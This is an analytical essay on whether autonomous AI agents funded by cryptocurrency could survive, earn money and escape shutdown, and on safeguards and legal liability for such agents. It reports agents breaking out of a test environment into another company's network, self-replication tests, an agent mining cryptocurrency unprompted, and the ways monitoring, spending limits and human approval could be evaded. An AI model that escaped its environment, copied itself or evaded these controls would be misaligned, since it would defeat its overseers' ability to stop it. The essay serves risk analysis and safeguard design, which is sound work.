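An agent may need very little AI capability to stay online. In a simulation, the self-copying video servers described in the previous section paid rent and bought new machines without any AI model. Open-weight models can probably do much more. The closed models that passed 60% of the UK AI Security Institute's simplified replication tasks dated from summer 2025 or earlier. If open-weight models lag closed ones by three to seven months, they would have reached a similar general level by early 2026. Passing those tasks is still well short of surviving for months while people try to remove the agent.

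Earning a living is harder because it depends on the competition. A customer who can hire a better model for the same price has no reason to hire the agent, and companies with newer models, staff and credit can also enter almost any business that an agent could start with a downloaded model. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball expects that agents doing online odd jobs would bid the price down until they earned barely enough to run, and he thinks many would turn to crime for better margins. Reliability is another constraint. Denis Romanovskiy, the chief AI officer of the software company Softswiss, said that weaknesses in planning, memory and tool use still limit how far agents can work without supervision or support themselves, according to Wu Shuo Blockchain, which cites Cybernews.

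Even an agent with a second-rate model can keep running without earning money if a sponsor funds it. Ball writes that he has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they don't believe software can be unsafe.

The skill needed to do serious harm also varies. Deceiving a stranger into sending money takes less skill than breaking into a well-defended bank. The first premise is therefore most plausible for attacks on strong targets and for earning money in competition with others, and least plausible for persistence. An agent on an open-weight model might be difficult to remove and still be no more than a nuisance, although many such agents committing petty fraud would be a larger problem.

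### How reliably companies can cut off access

Companies can withdraw their models. According to Blockchain Commons, an organisation that promotes computing outside such control, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer days after their release to comply with a US national security order. An agent that depended on either model would have lost access at the same time.

Cutting off one agent while serving millions of customers is a different problem, because the company can see accounts and requests but not intentions. Suppose a company has a million accounts that run agents, and 100 of these agents no longer have an operator. A detector that finds 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would lack an operator. The company would have to investigate every flagged account or close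 thousands of legitimate ones. An account whose operator has died or lost interest may look the same as before, particularly if the bills are still paid on time.

Even the owner of the machines may be slow to discover what agents are doing on them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. The agents did not need to buy computing power because they ran on OpenAI's own machines, and in Ball's account they did not try to copy their weights or find other machines. OpenAI could have turned them off at any point, but only if someone had noticed what they were doing.

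The third premise is therefore right about what the companies can do, but less reliable about when they will do it. An agent could do harm or earn money before it lost access, and what it could do afterwards would depend on whether it had another model to use.

### The case that agents are already beyond reach

Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly, argued in March on the Bankless podcast episode *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026) that AI agents' clearest advantage over people is that nobody can enforce the law against them. "You can't throw an AI agent in jail," he said, so he reasoned that crime is the thing an agent can do that is hard for a person.

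Qureshi is right that the threat of prison may not deter software, but he was describing an agent that is already self-sovereign, which is the point in dispute. His claim holds for a real agent only if a wallet and the open GPU markets are enough to keep it running while people try to stop it. Those markets are small. Akash listed 334 GPUs in early 2026, and if all of them had been H100s, they could have run about 20 copies of DeepSeek-R1. Police who can't arrest an agent can still seize its server, prosecute the people who knowingly help it and ask a stablecoin's issuer to freeze its coins.

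Ball makes a more careful case for a similar conclusion. He thinks today's frontier systems may already have the abilities that self-sovereignty requires. He considers it inevitable that groups of agents will combine models from different companies and spread over dozens of cloud providers, which would make them very hard to dismantle.

If a group's copies were spread evenly across 40 providers, one provider's refusal would remove only a fortieth of them. That answers the objection that a single company could shut the group down, but not the earlier objections that companies could act together or that the copies could share one model supplier. Ball offers reasoning but no measurements, and he accepts that running costs put a real limit on how far agents can multiply. Allen and colleagues say it is still an open question how realistic such threats are.

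### What an agent on open weights still lacks

An agent that runs a downloaded model doesn't need an account with a model company, but it can't train the next model. OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, while DeepSeek-R1 runs on 16. Even at the same efficiency, those 16 would need about 12 years to do what OpenAI's chips do in an hour. Training runs distributed over the internet are still far too small to close this gap.

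The agent therefore relies on companies to keep publishing weights. If they all stopped, its model would fall another month behind every month. After a year, a four-month lag would have become 16 months, and by the formula above the agent could complete tasks only one-sixteenth as long as those the best closed model could complete. The agent might improve its model by fine-tuning, but the companies would be improving theirs too, with far more hardware.

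The people trying to stop the agent would have newer models. A bank or cloud company that uses the best closed model gets a head start of several months to find flaws in its own systems and learn to recognise the agent's methods. A small business that updates its software once a year doesn't get this protection, so an agent with an older model might lose access to the best-defended targets and keep attacking the rest.

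It also still has to rent from someone, possibly one of the same companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer open-weight models on their clouds. On any cloud, the agent competes for chips with the frontier developers. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% during 2026, and suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were the likeliest cause. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If the payment were for Colossus 1 alone, it would come to

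$15 billion / (300,000 × 8,766 hours) ≈ $5.70

per H100-hour. The true figure is lower because of the part of Colossus 2, but it may still be well above the $2 used earlier to estimate an agent's budget. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that demand for text from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

The pressure could increase. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

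20% × (4/3)^t,

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and spending on that scale might not last. But if the share grew even half as fast, there would be fewer spare chips for anyone else to rent, with or without an identity check.

Permissionless money only helps an agent pay its host. It can't buy an unpublished model or a machine that has no owner. An unfreezable wallet makes little difference if the agent depends on a closed model, because it is easier to stop the agent through the model's supplier. If the agent runs on open weights, payments are one of the few remaining places to intervene, so it matters much more who can block them.

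### Measurements that would change the answer

Epoch AI's index doesn't measure how long an agent could look after itself. A more direct test would be to give the best open-weight models weeks-long jobs, on hardware an agent could plausibly afford, and compare their results with those of closed models. If they were nearly as successful, dependence on frontier companies would no longer be a good reason to dismiss permissionless money. If they usually failed within days, the sceptics would have a stronger case than the four-month lag suggests.

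The same comparison for paid work would show whether an agent using an older model can earn enough to cover its running costs. Researchers could offer identical jobs to agents with open-weight and closed models and let customers choose between them. An agent that needs the newest model to attract any customers is in a much weaker position than one that can support itself with cheap, routine work.

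It would also help if model companies reported how long they take to close an account after the first sign of unsupervised or harmful activity, and how many legitimate customers they cut off by mistake. A delay of hours would support the sceptics' third premise, while a delay of months would give an agent time to build up savings and move to another model.

Nobody has independently counted the machines that could run a strong open-weight model and whose owners would rent them to an unidentified customer for cryptocurrency. Investigators could contact every owner if there were a few hundred such machines, but with hundreds of thousands they would have to find the agent by its behaviour or its payments.

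## Proposed safeguards and who answers for an agent without an operator

Suppose an AI agent writes a smart contract for a savings club. Members deposit ether and should be able to withdraw it later with interest. Because of a bug, the contract accepts deposits but rejects every withdrawal. The operator turns the agent off when members complain, but the contract stays on the blockchain and new members keep paying in.

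Marino and Juels tell a harsher version of this story, in which the agent launches a pyramid scheme. They argue that cryptocurrency creates new kinds of AI harm that agents with only ordinary money would not cause, because of four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank or government runs the network, so nobody can close the club's account.
- Immutability: nobody can correct the contract's code or reverse the deposits.
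- Pseudonymity: members see only an address, which doesn't tell them who wrote the contract or whether the author was a person.
- Trustless exchange: the code makes payments automatically, so strangers can do business without trusting each other. Members may have joined because they expected the contract to pay them whoever was behind it.

Marino and Juels derive three "vectors" of harm from these properties. Sovereignty and immutability produce what they call autonomy, where people struggle to stop or undo what the agent does. Pseudonymity produces anonymity. If investigators can't trace a contract to the agent that wrote it, they can't turn that agent off, and it may write more contracts. They may not even realise that an agent is involved. Trustless exchange produces automaticity, where guaranteed payment helps an agent attract suppliers and collaborators, some of whom don't know they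 are working for software.

They also say that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because acquiring coins is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources. This is roughly true of bitcoin and large stablecoins but much less so of thinly traded memecoins.

### How new the danger is

Marino and Juels record several objections to their own argument, including that the four properties have gaps. If the savings club took USDC instead of ether, Circle could stop new deposits by blocking transfers to the contract. An investigator might also trace the fee for creating the contract to an exchange account with a name on it. Marino and Juels accept that such gaps make the harms milder, and several of their proposed safeguards depend on these gaps. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the harms are new in kind, because a club whose deposits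 an issuer can block looks much like an ordinary fraud that a bank was slow to notice.

Critics could also say that these harms are not new to blockchains, since a person could have written the same faulty contract and it would have been just as hard to remove. Marino and Juels reply that agents operate at a larger scale, make mistakes, pursue intermediate goals and may develop dangerous abilities. Their reply is persuasive about how often harm might occur, since one agent could write hundreds of contracts, but a contract is no harder to stop because an AI wrote it. The newer problem is that the agent can keep working after its operator has gone.

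Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift, the mining during ROME's training and the theft from aixbt show that agents make expensive mistakes, do things nobody asked for and lose money to attackers. People still controlled the agent in all three incidents, so none is an example of an agent without an operator.

The remaining objection, which Marino and Juels do not rule out, is that fears about AI errors and misaligned goals are overblown and that developers may learn to make agents safe. Better alignment would help with the pyramid scheme, but an aligned agent could still cause the harm in the savings club example through a programming error.

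### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues describe a more extreme danger, "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody could release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its restricted environment and copy itself. They warn that even an agent with a harmless purpose could do damage, because training rewards often fail to capture exactly what developers want, and money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. They ask, as an open research question, how anyone could detect and shut down such an agent on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene.

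In August 2026 they wrote that models could already copy themselves on the machine they ran on, but that copying to outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". They relied on tests by Black and colleagues, in which models completed many of the steps, such as starting servers at cloud companies, but not the whole sequence, with identity checks a particular problem.

The statement was already too strong when they published it. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had reported that Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied itself across four machines on three continents. Newer models were much better at this than older ones, with success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for Claude Opus 4, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a TechCrunch report. But the targets were vulnerable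 test machines, so the models did not have to rent anything or pass the identity checks that had stopped earlier models.

Anthropic published further tests in October. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens*, citing Reuters, reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete the process. GLM-5.2 and more capable models completed it in simplified environments from which the researchers had removed some security barriers. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that the team also ran one model, slowly, across 15 cheap Android TV devices. Anthropic said that small models could be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

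Experts disagreed about how worrying Anthropic's rogue AI scenario was. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

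*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking out of a test environment into other organisations' systems, which AI agents have already done, and a full escape, which is still hypothetical. According to Albeu, engineers had so far contained the incidents by switching the models off. Copying to outside machines is therefore now within reach in tests, but surviving on the open internet while people try to remove the copies is much harder.

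These tests also show a limit of financial safeguards, since a cap on an agent's wallet would not stop it from running on other people's devices without permission. Device owners would have to secure their devices instead. Anthropic recommends this in a passage quoted in the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, but adds that people should also prepare for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay".

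### What each safeguard would catch

Most proposed safeguards assume that somebody responsible sets up the agent or its account. Only a few also affect an agent whose makers wanted no controls.

| Safeguard | Who would apply it | Effect on an agent that never accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Model developers and people who build agents | None directly, but customers could refuse untested agents |
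| Spending limit | Owner of the account | Covers only coins in that account |
| Human co-signature | Owner of the account | Covers only coins in that account |
| Kill switch in a contract | Author of the contract | None, unless the contract already has one |
| Monitoring | Exchanges, tracing companies and cloud companies | Can find the agent, but someone else may have to stop it |
| Proof of human approval | Stablecoin issuers, exchanges and sellers | Can block payments that need their cooperation |

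#### Testing before release

Before developers give an agent a wallet, Marino and Juels want them to test whether it would create fraudulent contracts or hide its transactions. They also recommend testing agents that have no wallet, because an agent may learn to use cryptocurrency without being given the tools. ROME mined cryptocurrency without being asked, which supports this advice.

Agents can also be tested for self-copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent must keep an AI service running as demand changes. In a newer version, an automated process periodically shuts down parts of the service to free up resources. The agent might respond by copying itself, even without any desire to survive, because copying could be a way to do its job.

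Testing before release can easily miss rare failures. An agent that makes a harmful payment 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After release, it would make about 30 harmful payments in every 10,000. If the model has open weights, someone else can also change it after the tests.

Customers could ask for evidence about the specific agent they deal with. Allen and colleagues describe an audit in which a language model inspects an agent's private code inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and scores it for backdoors and known flaws. The hardware ties the score to a hash of the code, so a customer can check, without seeing the code, that the running agent is the one the model inspected. It is not yet clear how reliable these audits would be against code written to mislead the model.

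#### Spending limits and automatic pauses

Allen and colleagues argue that reputation systems are not enough, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. They propose limits that apply before any harm occurs, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash.

A circuit breaker and a daily cap work best together. Suppose an agent normally spends 20 USDC an hour and its breaker trips at 100 USDC an hour. An attacker who keeps total spending at 90 USDC an hour could bring it to 2,160 USDC in a day without tripping the breaker. A daily cap of 500 USDC would stop the payments in less than six hours. The cap alone would let the attacker take all 500 USDC within a minute, but the breaker would trip after 100.

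Both rules apply to an account rather than to the agent, so neither covers coins the agent earns at a different address with its own key.

#### Human co-signature

Requiring a person's signature has the same limitation, and it also takes up the person's time. Roberts (2026) reports in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* that Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, thinks human approval won't be practical once agents make trillions of transactions. At five seconds each, a trillion approvals would take about 700,000 people a year of full-time work.

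This is a good argument against approving every payment, but not against approving large or unusual ones. If only one payment in 10,000 needed a signature, 70 people could do the same job. They would still have to understand what they were signing, and Marino and Juels warn that an agent might deceive people into rubber-stamping its requests.

#### Kill switches in contracts

A kill switch would have helped the savings club. The agent could have written the contract so that a designated person could pause deposits without pausing withdrawals. A pause would not have fixed the withdrawal bug, but it would have kept new members from losing money.

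If only the agent has the key to the switch, the operator can't use the switch after turning the agent off. If a person has the key, members must trust that person, and anyone who steals it could shut the club down. Marino and Juels also suggest reversible transactions, which could return the deposits, but sellers would then risk having buyers take back their payments.

Some contracts have another weak point because they rely on an AI model, reached through an oracle, to interpret documents or news. Allen and colleagues propose that such a model should refuse to answer when the contract appears to have a harmful purpose. The model would need to see the contract's code, because a question that looks innocent alone may be part of a crime. It would sometimes refuse legitimate contracts and miss harmful ones, and not every oracle service would apply the check.

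#### Monitoring

Monitoring is one of the few safeguards that doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Marino and Juels recommend watching agents' known accounts and searching the blockchain for patterns that suggest an agent is at work. But simple trading programs have used blockchains for years, and they also trade quickly and at all hours. A pattern that rules out a human trader would not show whether the software is an AI agent or a harmless script, or whether it still has an operator.

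Registries can help identify cooperative agents. Allen and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents and their reputations on Ethereum. But putting a claim on a blockchain does not make it accurate, and an agent with something to hide has little reason to register.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests that governments and companies watch for unusual patterns in how software obtains computing power. For stopping an agent that copies itself, this is probably more useful than tracing payments, because a company that notices a burst of new servers may also be able to turn them off, while a tracing company has to find someone else to act.

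#### Proof of human approval

Marino and Juels propose that platforms with control over funds, such as some stablecoins, ask for evidence of human approval when a transaction looks abnormal. The evidence could be a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app. An agent whose operator had disappeared would fail this check unless someone else approved the payment. Approval would show that a person agreed, but not that the person understood the payment or could stop the agent.

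Wang's group instead proposes "proof of control", which would require an agent to prove that it had authority for each action and prevent it from falsifying its own records. According to Roberts, the method would rely partly on shared ledgers and cryptographic proofs, and the Linux Foundation houses the first version of the standard. Many of the group's members come from the blockchain industry and may benefit if others adopt its technology. The security expert Bruce Schneier is among the group's advisers, which gives the proposal some credibility but does not show that it works.

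Proof of control would catch an agent that exceeded its permissions. An agent that never had a proof-of-control system would be affected only if sellers and computing companies refused to serve it without a valid proof. They would lose customers by refusing, so some would probably refuse only if the law required it.

### Who pays for the harm

Roberts also reports that the broker Robinhood now lets its 29 million customers trade shares and cryptocurrency through agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of these agents makes a terrible trade, everyone knows who the customer and the broker are. The members of the savings club may have no known customer or broker to hold responsible, and they can't sue the agent itself. If 200 of them lost $50 each, none would have much reason to pay a lawyer.

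#### The developer

*Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The ruling suggests that courts can hold developers responsible for harm their AI systems cause, though it did not decide whether these developers were liable.

A developer's connection to an agent's actions is harder to prove after the agent has run for a long time, changed its strategies and copied itself, because its behaviour may no longer resemble what the developer wrote. But releasing an agent that can rewrite itself, with no way to stop it, is arguably a mistake in itself, whatever the agent does later.

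#### The deployer

The person who launched the agent, chose its goal and expected to profit is usually the more obvious defendant. Financial law complicates this because it focuses on who runs a business. Allen and colleagues explain that FinCEN's 2019 guidance counted mixers as money transmitters, which became a basis for the case against Roman Storm of Tornado Cash. That argument concerns maintaining the service more than writing its code. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is when an agent pays for, installs and maintains a service by itself.

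A court could fairly easily find that a deployer who still collects the agent's income or pays for its server is maintaining it. A deployer who launched the agent, gave up the keys and never touched it again would not be maintaining it, so a claim based on the decision to launch might work better.

#### The host and the token holders

The owner of the machine may be the easiest person to find, but may know nothing about the agent. Marino and Juels point out that well-meaning suppliers of computing power can serve a harmful agent without realising that their customer is software. Holding these owners liable for everything their customers do would drive many honest ones out of the market. Making them liable only after they receive a credible warning would be fairer, and would also give them a reason to turn the agent off.

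A token holder who votes to keep a harmful agent running has done much more than one who bought $30 of its memecoin as a joke, and most holders of agent tokens have no gains from which to compensate anyone. *Self-Sovereign Agent* would keep liability for people who "materially enable or benefit from deployment", especially if they omitted required safeguards. That wording could cover developers, hosts and token holders, so a court would have to decide how much help or profit was enough to make someone liable.

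#### The agent's own money

The paper also considers giving agents a limited legal status, like that of a company. Victims could then sue the agent, and courts could fine it or order it to stop. The law could require it to buy insurance or post a bond to cover any damage. This status would serve a practical purpose and wouldn't imply that an agent has human-like rights.

A bond of $10,000 would cover the savings club's losses. The blogging agent in the earlier budget example had at most $32 a week left over, so saving that much would take it about six years. Somebody else would have to put up the money, and an insurer or sponsor with $10,000 at risk would probably demand a way to stop the agent. For agents that barely cover their costs, the main benefit of a bond may be that it makes someone responsible for them again.

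If agents had full legal personhood, people could launch one, let it take the blame and keep the profits. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore recommends giving courts power over the agent's assets while keeping the people behind it liable. Courts could use that power much more easily against stablecoins than against bitcoin. Allen and colleagues mention another proposal, programmable arbitration. A contract could, for example, hold part of the agent's payment until an arbitrator had settled any complaint. This would help customers who agreed to it beforehand, but not strangers whom the agent harmed.

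#### Whether liability would deter anyone

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that the threat of legal action is unlikely to prevent such agents. Deterrence depends on a court being able to identify an owner and hold them to account, but some people may launch agents anonymously, for ideological reasons or out of malice. The paper concludes that central control affects how common these agents are but not whether they exist, and that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did.

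This is a fair warning about determined people, but the founders of the best-known projects so far, including Ayrey, Wen, Tong and Pash, have publicly attached their names to their agents. Founders of successful agent tokens have tended to do the same. Liability would give such founders a strong reason to keep a working off switch. It would have much less effect on someone who wanted neither credit nor profit and had already given up control.
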